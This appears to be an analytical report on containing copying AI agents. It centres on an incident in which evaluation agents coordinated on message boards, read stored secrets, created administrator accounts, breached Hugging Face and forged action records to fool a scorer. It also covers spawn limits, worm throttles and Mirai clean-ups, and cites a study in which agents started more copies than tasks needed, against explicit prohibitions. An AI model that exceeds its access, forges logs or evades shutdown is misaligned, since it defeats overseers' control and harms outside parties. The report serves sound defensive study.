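| First message to first sighting by staff, 12 to about 26 May | about 2 weeks | alert (a signal existed, but no rule flagged it) |
| First sighting to the next alert, 27 June | about a month | assessment |
| Alert to repository offline, 27 June to 5 July | 8 days | decision |
| Return to the internet to the next alert, 8 to 19 July | 11.5 days | alert |
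| Alert to first stopped runs, 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes | assessment, decision and action |
| First stopped runs to last checkpoint, 19 to 29 July | about 10 days | completeness |

### Where the time went

Stopping the runs was one of the fastest steps. Most of the delay came before anyone decided to act, and staff took another ten days to find everything still running.

The agents left plenty of evidence during the longest wait for an alert. Between 8 and 13 July, they sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. These covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. More agents produced more evidence, but that could not lead to earlier detection while no monitor was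 reading it.

On 27 June, by contrast, the alert worked and the responders largely understood what they had found. The eight-day delay came from the decision to let the evaluation continue. But stopping it might not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. The 5 July clean-up erased the old message board, but OpenAI had trained the main model while its agents were using such boards. When evaluations resumed, new agents built another board within about a day.

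One team saw warning signs in late May, but on 5 July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not recognise the significance of the agents' communication. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded sooner to the early signals.

Even in the five and a half hours on 19 July, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool, and gained control of a machine outside their environment. At 16:48 they created an administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later. At 17:34, three minutes before the first runs stopped, an agent solved the test it had originally been given.

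Some of that access came from material that earlier agents had left behind. According to OpenAI, agents running on a different model found it in the repository and used it to regain administrator control. Shutting down every earlier agent would not have prevented this, because later agents could still have read the material.

All three alerts fell on a weekend, as did most of the intrusion at Hugging Face. Neither company blames the weekend for its delays, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists among its improvements that a serious signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

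### How well other accounts support the dates

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. Their timeline mostly matches OpenAI's to within minutes where the two overlap. For example, they put the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July, and OpenAI puts it at 09:41.

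This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts and the investigators relied partly on its timeline. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, but they saw only one transcript from before 7 July, and OpenAI's response was outside its scope. So the decision on 27 June and everything from 19 July on rest on OpenAI's account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) give matching dates but take them from OpenAI.

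Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own records. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, the last at 14:14 on 13 July. The end date matches the other accounts. Agents first ran commands on a third company's computers at 04:01 on 9 July according to Hugging Face, but at 08:30 according to OpenAI. That gap of four and a half hours hardly matters in a window of 12 days, but copies that double every 45 minutes would double about six times in it.

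At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all those that had been coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them, but do not know which one. The attack therefore lost much of its force a week before OpenAI's alert, apparently for reasons unrelated to detection.

The accounts also differ on whether the logs are reliable. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its monitors. Wijk and colleagues found forged records of agents' actions in at least 96 of the transcripts that OpenAI gave them, or about 7%. All were small tests, and the forgeries were aimed at an automated scorer, not human investigators. Still, a monitor that relied only on those records could have missed what the agents were doing.

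Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. They found several errors in the analysis, expect that others remain, and cannot rule out that the agents they used for it misled them.

### What a 12-day window would allow

Suppose a single copy had started replicating on 8 July and one shutdown could stop at most 1,000 copies. Reaching 1,000 copies takes about ten doublings, so one shutdown could still have stopped every copy on 20 July only if the number of copies had doubled no faster than about every 1.2 days. Counting from the first message on 12 May instead gives 68 days and a minimum doubling time of 6.8 days, though that period includes the clean-up on 5 July.

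Copies that doubled every two days, as a lineage on household devices might, would have numbered 64 after 12 days. At the Toronto worm's average pace of one doubling every 38 hours, there would have been about 190. Even at the slowest rate estimated from Palisade's trials, one doubling every nine hours, copies would have filled every available machine long before the response.

Hugging Face responded faster. About 58 hours passed between the first extraction of its data and the agents' last action, which would be short enough for a doubling time of 5.8 hours or more. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If so, Hugging Face noticed within hours, and most of the delay came after that. Its security systems had produced several signals, but according to noze, nobody had connected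 them or raised the alerts' severity as they should have.

OpenAI later tested its expanded monitoring on records of the incident. It concluded that the system would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The page would have gone out by the early hours of 10 July, at least nine days before the real alert. If staff had then stopped the runs within half an hour, the window from 8 July would have been at most 53 hours, and one shutdown could have contained a lineage that doubled every 5.3 hours.

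The estimate is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But it comes from OpenAI, which built the monitors and had used hindsight to improve its review methods for recognising this kind of behaviour. A test on a known incident can't show how well the monitors would catch something unfamiliar. The estimate also assumes that a page leads to a shutdown, but the alert on 27 June didn't lead to one.

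Monitoring on this scale takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to run, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), though the figure varies widely between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not reveal how much of its total computing it monitors, so the total computing power used for monitoring is unknown.

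### How long ordinary intruders stay hidden

A single incident is a weak basis for planning. Mandiant, a security firm that companies hire to investigate break-ins, publishes yearly figures for *dwell time*, the number of days an intruder is present before someone detects them. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 in 2024. Fixed Intel lists 146 days for 2015 and ten for 2023, the figure Air and colleagues compared with their copying times.

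Mandiant attributes the recent rise to intruders who stay hidden for a long time, often on network equipment that produces few security records. Cases of espionage and of North Korean IT workers hired under false pretences averaged 122 days, according to Endigest. More such cases in a year raise the median even if every company detects ordinary intrusions as quickly as before, so the rise does not necessarily mean that defenders have become slower.

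Victims who discovered the intrusion themselves took a median of nine days, compared with 25 days for those told by an outsider, longform.social reports. If a shutdown can reach up to 1,000 copies, nine days is fast enough only if the number of copies takes at least 22 hours to double, and 25 days only if it takes at least two and a half days. Some of the difference is probably because companies with poor monitoring are more likely to need an outsider to tell them.

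Detection by an outsider is also of limited use if the outsider does not know whom to notify. Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

Dwell time is a poor substitute for the response window of a copying lineage. It ends at detection, so it leaves out the time needed to stop the intruder. Mandiant's cases were all serious enough to investigate, so they exclude both intrusions that an automatic system blocked within seconds and those that nobody discovered. A median also does not show how long the slow cases lasted, and those cases produce most of the copies when growth is exponential.

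A growing lineage should also be easier to notice than a human spy who does as little as possible for months, but the July incident is a reason not to rely on this. OpenAI took 11.5 days to raise an alert, even though hundreds of agents were extremely active for days. That delay is not far from Mandiant's median for intruders, who were often trying to hide.

### Whether rogue agents could outlast a shutdown

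An AI company that detects agents running on its systems without permission might still fail to remove them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk of such *rogue deployments*. To survive a serious attempt at removal, the agents would need computing power that staff could not find or could not switch off, and they would have to keep it during the search.

Wijk and colleagues cite METR's report as evidence that agents were less reliable than human experts and had much worse judgment, which would make it hard for them to win a long contest with a security team. They also cite its finding that agents often broke rules and acted deceptively on hard tasks, which could make them harder to find. METR's assessment period ended on 16 March, almost two months before the first message on OpenAI's repository, so its evidence predates the agents that broke into Hugging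 Face.

Those agents did little to resist losing access. After Hugging Face revoked their credentials, some reported the problem on the message board and others decided to wait until the service recovered. But they were trying to pass a test, and an agent trying to stay running might have prepared for losing access. The reuse of leftover material on 19 July also showed that their access to OpenAI's systems had outlasted the agents themselves.

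All of the agents, even those that controlled computers elsewhere, also depended on OpenAI's evaluation system to keep running, so none could continue from Hugging Face's servers once staff stopped the runs. The incident therefore can't show whether OpenAI could have removed agents that had copied their own weights to outside machines.

### Automatic and human responses

Apart from the unexplained stop on 12 July, people carried out every shutdown in this incident. The next table compares their speed with faster alternatives. It assumes one copy at the start of each period and a shutdown that reaches 1,000 copies.

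| Response | Time | Shortest doubling time it could contain |
|---|---|---|
| Median dwell time in 2025 (detection only) | 14 days | 1.4 days |
| OpenAI, 8 to 20 July | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | 2.4 days | 5.8 hours |
| OpenAI on 19 July, alert to first stop | 5.6 hours | 34 minutes |
| OpenAI's new targets for alert and decision | 1 hour | 6 minutes |
| Automatic stop (illustrative) | 10 seconds | 1 second |

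The last three rows leave out the time before a monitor notices anything, so the real limits are longer. OpenAI's new targets are 30 minutes to issue an alert after monitoring picks up suspicious activity, and another 30 minutes for staff to decide. An hour would be fast enough for agents that have to copy their own weights, at the speeds researchers have measured so far. With a doubling time of 45 minutes, one copy would become two or three in that hour. An hour would be too slow for subagents, which a platform can start in seconds. If their number doubled every ten seconds, one would become about 1,000 in 100 seconds, before anyone had opened the alert.

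Continuous monitoring matters as much as a fast decision. An earlier OpenAI system reviewed agents' work within 30 minutes of completion, according to Blockchain News. That is quick for a short coding task, but many of the agents in July ran for several days, so a review at the end would have come too late. The new system checks the model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators.

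Ordinary attackers also leave people less time to make decisions than they used to. In 2022, a criminal group that gained access to a network typically took more than eight hours to hand that access to another group for extortion. By 2025 this had fallen to 22 seconds, Endigest reports.

The main argument against automatic shutdown is that most alerts may be false. If only one in 100 is genuine, a system that stops a run at every alert will interrupt 99 legitimate runs for each real incident. Those interruptions are easier to justify when copies multiply quickly. Suppose ten copies are running when a genuine alert fires, and people would need 5 hours and 34 minutes to stop them, as they did on 19 July. With a doubling time of 45 minutes, an automatic stop would prevent about 1,700 further copies, or about 17 for each legitimate run interrupted. With a doubling time of 12 hours, it would prevent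 only about four, and waiting for a person would make more sense.

False alarms also tire the people who review them. OpenAI's announcements don't include a false-alarm rate for the new monitors, so outsiders can't estimate how often the monitors would interrupt legitimate work.

For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff asked whether the evaluation had to stop and concluded that it did not. The alert was correct, so under the new rule they would have had difficulty justifying that decision. The rule still depends on somebody answering the page. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody does, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

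Pausing a run loses less work than ending it, if the system saves the agent's state and can resume later. An automatic pause would stop the copies from multiplying while a person decides what to do, and a false alarm would lose half an hour of work instead of several days. By comparison, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the July incident, partly because of the breach and partly because of concerns about a more capable model.

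Automation can also speed up the assessment, although it can cause problems of its own. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands, so the team had to switch to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. Hugging Face now advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

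## Limits on spawning and what each one achieves

A spawn limit is a rule, enforced outside the agent, on how many copies agents may start, how fast, or at what cost. The platform applies it to every copy whether or not anyone has noticed a problem, so it works during delays like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents were back on the internet for eleven and a half days before the next alert.

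The effect of a spawning limit depends heavily on whether it is worded to apply to each agent or to the whole platform. A limit of two new copies per hour for each agent still allows exponential growth, with a doubling time of 21 minutes, whereas the same limit for the whole platform allows 49 copies after a day.

### Six kinds of limit

The table starts each case with one copy. The figures are illustrative.

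| Limit | Example | Growth | After one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate per agent | 2 an hour each | exponential | 7 × 10^20 copies, if machines never ran out |
| Rate for the platform | 2 an hour in total | linear | 49 copies |
| Cap on running copies | 64 | exponential, then flat | 64 copies |
| Shared budget | 100 copy-hours | exponential until spent | none, after a peak of 93 (if D is 45 minutes) |
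| Attempts per copy | 2, with a third succeeding | dies out | 3 copies ever started, on average |
| Expiring permission | 6 hours | unchanged while renewal continues | no limit |

A per-agent rate limit only lowers the growth rate r. Even the 21-minute doubling time assumes that each copy spaces out its spawning over the hour. If the rule allows two spawns in any hour, a new copy can start two at once, and each of those can immediately do the same. The lineage then grows almost as fast as the platform can start instances. To prevent this, a new copy has to start with no allowance and build one up over time.

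A platform-wide rate limit of m new copies per hour gives N(T) = N₀ + mT, so the deadline for a shutdown is

T ≤ (K − N₀)/m

At a fixed rate of two copies an hour, a shutdown reach K of 200 gives a deadline of about four days. Doubling K doubles this deadline, whereas under exponential growth it adds only one doubling time. The average number of copies can also be safely predicted from the average response window, because a long delay adds no more copies per hour than a short one.

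A cap on running copies holds however late the response comes, but it doesn't limit how many copies start over time. If 64 copies are running and each lasts an hour before a new one replaces it, the lineage starts more than 1,500 in a day. The copies can also fill the cap and keep legitimate work from starting.

Under a budget, the first agent receives a fixed amount of running time or money and must give each copy it starts part of what is left. The whole lineage can then never use more than the original amount. This doesn't directly limit the peak number of copies, since a budget of 100 copy-hours allows one copy to run for 100 hours or 100 copies to run for one hour. For a lineage that starts with one copy and grows exponentially, the peak is 1 + rB, where r is the continuous growth rate per hour and B is the budget in copy-hours. With a doubling time of 45 minutes, a budget of 100 copy-hours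 runs out after about five hours, when 93 copies are running. With a doubling time of ten seconds, it runs out after two and a half minutes, when about 25,000 are running. Deducting a fixed amount for each start limits the peak however fast the copies double. If each start uses half a copy-hour, the same budget allows at most 200 starts.

A lifetime limit on offspring caps the reproduction number R. If each copy may start only one other, the lineage gains one copy per generation. If the limit applies to attempts instead, R also depends on the success rate. At Qwen3.6-27B's rate of one in three, two attempts per copy would give an R of 0.67, and three would give 1. But the limit has to tighten as models improve, because at a success rate of 81%, two attempts would give an R of 1.6.

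An expiring permission lets a copy run for a set time unless a system outside the agent renews it. It doesn't limit growth while renewal continues, but once renewal stops, every copy stops within that time, including copies that nobody has found. This works only if each new copy inherits its parent's expiry time. If each copy received a new full term instead, the lineage could continue indefinitely. Ending renewal should also block new copies from starting, because a lineage that doubles every 45 minutes can grow 256-fold during a six-hour permission. The machine running the copy also has to enforce the expiry, and if a copy moves to a machine elsewhere, that machine may not enforce it.

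### A design for a one-day response

Suppose an operator needs 24 hours to notice unauthorised copying and shut it down, and one shutdown can stop up to 200 instances. Ordinarily, 40 instances are running when those 24 hours begin, including the first unauthorised copy.

With only a per-agent rate limit, the number of instances could grow fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, before it exceeded K. D would therefore have to be at least 10.3 hours, so each agent could start only one copy every 15 hours on average. That limit would leave no margin, and an agent that needed three helpers would wait almost two days for them.

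A platform-wide limit of four starts an hour is easier to live with, because one agent can use all four. After 24 hours, at most 136 instances are running, 64 fewer than the shutdown can reach. Measured in time, the margin is 16 hours, because the number reaches 200 only after 40. (A counter that resets on the hour can let through 100 starts in 24 hours instead of 96, which reduces the margin to 60 instances.)

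The operator then adds a cap of 180 running instances in case one of these assumptions is wrong.

| Case | Rate limit only | Rate limit and cap |
|---|---|---|
| 40 running at the start, response after 24 hours | 136 | 136 |
| 100 running at the start, response after 24 hours | 196 | 180 |
| 40 running at the start, response after 48 hours | 232 | 180 |
| Rate limit fails, D is 10 seconds | over 200 within 24 seconds | 180 |

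The cap matters most if one day is only the average response window. If the response has the same chance of taking effect in every hour, it takes longer than 40 hours in 19% of incidents, and the rate limit alone would fail in those incidents.

A daily budget of copy-hours can stop unauthorised copying even if nobody notices it. The usual 40 instances use 960 copy-hours a day. If the budget were 1,500, unauthorised copying at the full rate would exhaust it after about 19 hours, when 117 instances would be running. Legitimate work would stop too, so the operator would soon hear about it.

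The shutdown also has to reach every instance, so the agents must have no credentials or network access that would let them start copies elsewhere.

### Fork bombs and quotas

Operating systems have long faced a small version of this problem in the fork bomb, a program that starts copies of itself, which start more, until the computer can't start anything else. Unix-like systems can cap the number of processes each user may run, which keeps the rest of the machine usable.

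The cap leaves the fork bomb running. The user may be unable to start the command that would stop it, because that command needs a process too. Killing the copies one at a time makes room for the survivors to start replacements, so administrators usually freeze all of them before killing any. An operator shutting down a lineage of agents should likewise block new starts before stopping the running agents.

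Larger systems limit spawning with quotas. Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster of machines, lets an administrator limit how many instances a section of the cluster may hold and how much processing power and memory they may request. It checks the quota when it receives a request for a new instance, so lowering the quota later doesn't stop instances already running. Cloud companies also limit how many processors an account can rent in each region. Their spending alerts are weaker protection, since an alert usually sends a message without stopping anything, and the billing data behind it can be hours old.

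### The virus throttle and the limit on total scans

Williamson's *Throttling Viruses* (2002) proposed limiting how fast a computer could contact machines it had not recently contacted. The limit would mainly affect worms, because a worm contacts as many new addresses as it can, while ordinary computers mostly return to the same few.

Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built a throttle that remembered five recent addresses. It let connections to those addresses through at once and queued connections to any others, releasing one address from the queue per second. If the queue reached 100, the throttle blocked all further connections.

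The rate limit slows a worm by letting through one connection to a new address per second and queuing the rest, and the block stops the worm when the queue reaches 100. Together they stopped the Nimda worm in a quarter of a second, after one connection had got out. A test worm that tried 20 new addresses a second lasted 5.4 seconds and made five connections. The queue grows only if a worm tries more than one new address per second, so a slower worm never triggers the block. With Code Red's 360,000 vulnerable machines, a copy scanning once a second would still find about 0.3 new victims an hour, and the number of infected machines would double every 2.3 hours.

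The share of machines with a throttle mattered as much as speed. Without throttles, Nimda infected all 16 machines on a network in just over 20 minutes. Throttling a quarter or half of them made little difference. With three-quarters throttled, the worm reached only about half of the machines in the same time, and with all of them throttled it could not spread. A throttle restricts only what leaves a machine, so unthrottled machines go on infecting others. In a large population with random scanning, throttling three-quarters of the machines would quadruple D, but growth would still be exponential.

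*Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) limits the total number of addresses a machine can contact instead of the rate. If a fraction p of all addresses is vulnerable and each copy can try at most S addresses, a copy infects Sp others on average. This is the worm's reproduction number, so the worm is certain to die out if S is no more than 1/p. That limit is 11,930 addresses for Code Red and, with an estimated 120,000 vulnerable machines, 35,791 for Slammer. It doesn't depend on the scan rate, because a slower worm takes longer to use up its allowance but infects no more machines with it.

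A limit just below the threshold can still allow a sizeable outbreak. For a Code Red outbreak that starts on ten machines, Sellke and colleagues calculated these totals:

| Addresses allowed per machine | Total infected in 95% of outbreaks |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | at most 150 |
| 7,500 | at most 50 |
| 5,000 | at most 27 |

Simulations with the limit at 10,000 agreed closely with the theory. In one run the worm infected about 300 machines over its lifetime, but fewer than 30 were active at any moment because machines dropped out once they had used up their allowance. A single shutdown has to reach only the active machines, so the ability to reach 30 at once (K = 30) would have been enough in that run.

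Limiting how many different addresses a computer could contact seemed unlikely to disrupt ordinary users much. Sellke and colleagues examined 30 days of traffic from 1,645 computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory. 97% of the computers contacted fewer than 100 different addresses and the busiest contacted about 4,000, so a monthly limit of 5,000 would not have interrupted any of them.

The scheme depends on two conditions. First, the operator has to estimate the number of vulnerable machines in advance. If there were 500,000 instead of 360,000, the threshold would fall to about 8,600, and a limit of 10,000 would let the worm grow. A limit of 5,000 would still contain the worm even if the true number were twice the estimate. Second, any machine that reaches its limit has to be checked thoroughly before it gets a new allowance. If those checks missed half of the infections, the average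 infected machine would receive two allowances, and R would rise from 0.84 to 1.68.

For an agent that succeeds in one attempt out of three, the equivalent of Code Red's 11,930 addresses is only three attempts.

### Agents that started more copies than a task needed

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* tested whether agents limit their own copying, using 21 model configurations, ten trials each, in two situations on a Kubernetes cluster. The instructions didn't mention copying. A new instance included the weights for models with public weights, but only the program and its settings for hosted models.

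In one situation, the agent ran an overloaded service, and three instances were enough to fix the problem. The overuse rate is the share of trials in which the agent used more instances than the task needed, and it was above zero for 14 of the 21 configurations. In the other situation, the agent had to keep the service available while an automated process kept removing instances. The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which reports the same test, says that 11 configurations used more instances than needed in that situation.

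| Model | Overuse rate under high load | Overuse rate when instances were disappearing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |

Good behaviour in one situation did not reliably predict good behaviour in the other. Claude Sonnet 4 never overshot under high load but did so in nine of ten trials when its instances were disappearing. The zero for Qwen-2.5-72B in the last column is misleading. In a trial that the February report describes, this model repeatedly tried to expand the shrinking service to nine instances, which evidently didn't count as overuse under this measure.

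Rates also don't show how far the agents overshot. GPT-4o overshot in only one of its ten trials under high load, but it created 38 instances in total, and at least 11 of them must have come from that trial. Gemini 2.5 Flash created an average of nine excess instances per trial when its service was shrinking, with a standard deviation almost as large. A cap of three instances would have prevented all the overuse under high load and still let the agents finish the task, but most operators don't know the right number so exactly in advance.

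*Dive into the Agent Matrix* also repeated the high-load test with a written prohibition, telling four models not to consume or interfere with any cluster resources. o4-mini started copies in two of ten trials, down from nine, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying altogether. Qwen3-32B (with its reasoning mode off) still copied itself in nine trials and made more copies than the task needed in seven. Claude Sonnet 4 started copies in every trial, though never more than the task needed, which contradicts the paper's description of the Claude models as complying perfectly. The prohibition conflicted with the task, which was hard to complete without more resources.

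When the instructions added that failure would lead to shutdown and replacement, o4-mini copied itself in three of ten trials instead of two, and overshot in two instead of none. The paper interprets this as a tendency to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake, but a difference of one or two trials is weak evidence for that. With so few trials, a model that never overshot could also have a true overuse rate of about a quarter. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to newer ones. Even for newer models, though, an instruction does not enforce a spawn limit, because it works only if the agent follows it.

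The July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which first reported the high-load test, says that the cluster had quotas and access controls, but that agents received full administrative rights where necessary. The experiments therefore can't show how well quotas restrain agents that lack such rights. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* leaves stricter controls to future work and argues that its set-up resembles that of individual developers and small teams, who often give agents direct control of a cluster. It mentions one user whose misconfigured agent added instances indefinitely, but gives no further details.

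### Where limits stop working

A spawning limit works only on resources that its enforcer controls. The coding agent's cluster had a cap of 64 instances, but the next instance started on a rented server, where the cap did not apply. Reid and colleagues describe how control weakens as agents cross organisational boundaries. When several organisations run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, none of them can act on the whole environment. On the open internet, no central authority governs all the agents, so nobody can set a limit that covers them all.

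Several accounts with one provider can cause the same problem. A cap of 64 per account allows 256 copies across four accounts. If copies can open accounts themselves, even a strict rate limit no longer keeps growth linear. If they open one new account per existing account per day on average, the number of accounts doubles about every 17 hours, and before long the number of copies does too. A provider has to apply its limit to the customer behind the accounts, and check who that is before granting a new allowance.

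An agent with administrative rights can raise its own quota. On Linux, the per-user cap on processes doesn't apply to processes with certain administrative rights. The agents in the July incident gained administrator control of a software repository, so an operator can't assume that agents will have only the rights it gave them. It is safer to enforce the limit from a separate system for which no agent has credentials. An operator could also delay every quota increase for longer than the response window, so that staff have time to notice any they didn't request. This would delay legitimate increases too.

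A more ordinary mistake is to count the wrong thing. A quota on Kubernetes instances doesn't count the processes inside each one, so ten copies could run in a single instance. A quota on processor use would limit them if each ran its own model, but copies that call a hosted model need very little computing power. The provider's limit on model use is more likely to constrain those copies.

### The cost to legitimate work

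The worm limits interfered so little with normal use because ordinary computers stayed far below them. The busiest machine in the Berkeley data contacted 4,000 addresses in a month, about a third of Code Red's threshold. Agent platforms have no such gap, because a legitimate job the size of OpenAI's 10,000-agent run on a mathematical problem looks much like a lineage out of control. Under the worked design's limit of four starts an hour, starting all the agents in such a job would take more than three months.

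A rate limit delays legitimate jobs less if it allows short bursts. The operator in the worked design could let unused starts build up to 40. In the worst case, 40 instances are already running, another 40 start at once and 96 more start over the day. The total of 176 still satisfies the containment condition. A legitimate job gets its 40 helpers immediately, then waits ten hours for the full allowance to return. Queueing excess requests, as the virus throttle did, also does less harm than refusing them, because a job that waits can still finish.

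When a job needs thousands of agents, it makes more sense to restrict which agents can start others than to limit how many run. Most of them probably don't need to start others. If only 20 coordinators can start workers, up to 500 each, and no agent can create another coordinator, the job can have 10,000 workers but the number can't grow exponentially. The workers lose some flexibility, since they have to ask a coordinator before dividing a task among new agents. If each worker asked once a day, there would be about seven requests a minute, too many for a person to review carefully. Software would have to decide, and it would need criteria for refusing some of them.

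The operator still has to be able to stop all 10,000 agents. It can build one shutdown that reaches all of them, or divide the job into 50 groups of 200, each with its own cap and shutdown. Staff can then stop one group without interrupting the other 49. But the division works only if agents in one group can't start copies in another. It also makes collaboration across the whole job harder, and that collaboration may be the reason for running 10,000 agents together.

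## Stopping copies that no single switch reaches

An operator can divide 10,000 agents into groups and stop each group separately because it owns every machine and can list what each one is running. The coding agent's 65th instance, on its rented server, isn't on that list. Suppose it copies itself to a server in another country, and the next copy runs on a television box in someone's home. Two hosting companies and an internet provider would then have to act to stop all three. None of them knows about the copies on the others' networks, and the software company may not know about any of the copies.

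Stopping a single unauthorised instance would end the problem, but once it has copied itself, any surviving copy can restart growth, so responders have to find them all. That can be hard even for an organisation that controls its own machines. In July 2026, OpenAI needed about ten days after the first shutdowns to find the last checkpoint.

### The odds of stopping every copy

Suppose responders stop each copy with probability s, independently of the others. The chance that they stop all N copies is s^N.

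| Copies | s = 99% | s = 99.9% | s = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.005% | 37% |

If there are ten times as many copies, responders need a failure rate ten times lower to have the same chance of stopping them all. With 1,000 copies, a 99% chance of stopping every one means missing only one copy in 100,000 on average.

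A missed copy doesn't always restart growth, because its lineage may die out by chance. If R is 2, half of the survivors' lineages die out. For 1,000 copies at s = 99.9%, this raises the chance of no regrowth from 37% to 61%. For 10,000 copies, the chance is still only 0.7%. These chances may be too high, since responders probably miss the best hidden copies, which would also last longer than average.

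Copies on the same company's servers tend to be removed or missed together. Suppose 1,000 copies are spread evenly over ten hosting companies, and each company has a 99.9% chance of removing all of its copies and otherwise removes none. The chance of a complete shutdown is then 99%, although responders miss one copy on average. Failures are rarer than if each copy were removed independently, but each one leaves at least 100 copies running. The number of organisations that have to act therefore matters more than the number of copies. Real organisations are less dependable than this. If 20 companies each have an independent 90% chance of acting in time, all 20 do so only 12% of the time.

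### How much time a partial clean-up buys

If a clean-up removes a share c of the copies, the survivors need log₂(1/(1 − c)) doublings to restore the old number. After a clean-up that removes 99%, they need 6.6 doublings, which take five hours at a doubling time of 45 minutes, a little over three days at 12 hours, and 13 days at two days. Removing 99.9% adds another 3.3 doublings, though finding those last few copies may take more work than finding all the others.

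Repeated clean-ups can still succeed if they come often enough. If responders remove a share c of the copies every w days, the population shrinks from one clean-up to the next only if

D > w / log₂(1/(1 − c))

Removing 99% of the copies every week shrinks the population if the doubling time is longer than about 25 hours. But this assumes that each clean-up finds 99% of the copies the previous one missed. If some machines are permanently out of reach and copies on them can still spread, the clean-ups will never eliminate every copy.

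### How quickly people cleared Mirai from their devices

Botnets, networks of infected devices that someone controls remotely, are evidence of how fast real clean-ups work. Mirai spread by scanning for poorly secured devices such as cameras and routers, and infected more than 600,000 of them at its peak in 2016, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*.

Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, traced infected addresses to more than 21,000 separately managed networks. About 88% of the addresses belonged to home broadband providers, which can identify and contact the customers using them. The researchers therefore worked with a European provider that had several million customers.

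From November 2017, researchers randomly assigned customers with a Mirai infection to one of three groups. The provider quarantined the first group, limiting their connection to 41 approved websites and showing them a page that explained the problem. It sent the second group only an email and told the third nothing for two weeks. The researchers counted a customer as clean if the infection disappeared within 14 days and they didn't see it again in the following 21. They also followed a separate group of business customers who received no notification.

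| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time | Population shrinks if D is longer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours | 3.8 days |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours | 6.6 days |
| No notification | 43 | 74% | 66 hours | 7.2 days |
| Business, no notification | 62 | 58% | 198 hours | 11 days |

NDTV reports that Anthropic's researchers cite the 92% and 74% figures as evidence for quarantine. The last column is calculated from the study's results, assuming that infections are cleared at a constant rate d. If 8% of infections remain after 14 days, then e^(−14d) = 0.08 and d is 0.18 per day. The population shrinks only if its growth rate r is smaller than d, which means a doubling time longer than ln 2/d, or 3.8 days. If a lineage would otherwise double every two days, quarantine at this rate would lengthen its doubling time to 4.2 days but wouldn't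 stop its growth.

These thresholds are rough. With only 40 customers in the quarantine group, the 95% confidence interval for the 92% runs from 80% to 97%, which puts the threshold anywhere between 2.7 and 6 days. They also depend on three assumptions:

- *Clearing is steady.* In the study, it was fast at first and then slowed. Half of the quarantined customers were clean after 26 hours, but steady removal would have taken 92. Growth depends on how long infections last on average, so the few that outlast the study matter a great deal. If the remaining 8% lasted another 100 days on average, the threshold would be about a week instead of 3.8 days.
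- *The provider knows about every infection.* It relied on reports from one outside organisation, which on a typical day listed only about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers could see. If quarantine reached a tenth of infections and the rest cleared at the 74% rate, the threshold would be 6.8 days, hardly better than with no notification.
- *Copies are as easy to remove as Mirai.* Mirai usually ran only in a device's memory, so switching the device off and on again removed it. This probably explains much of the clearing in the group that received no notification. An AI agent that started again with its device would not disappear this way.

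Çetin and colleagues restarted seven infected devices in a laboratory and reconnected them to the internet, and six were infected again within an hour. Yet of 97 customers in an earlier part of the study, only five had another infection in the next five months. The researchers found no satisfactory explanation for the difference.

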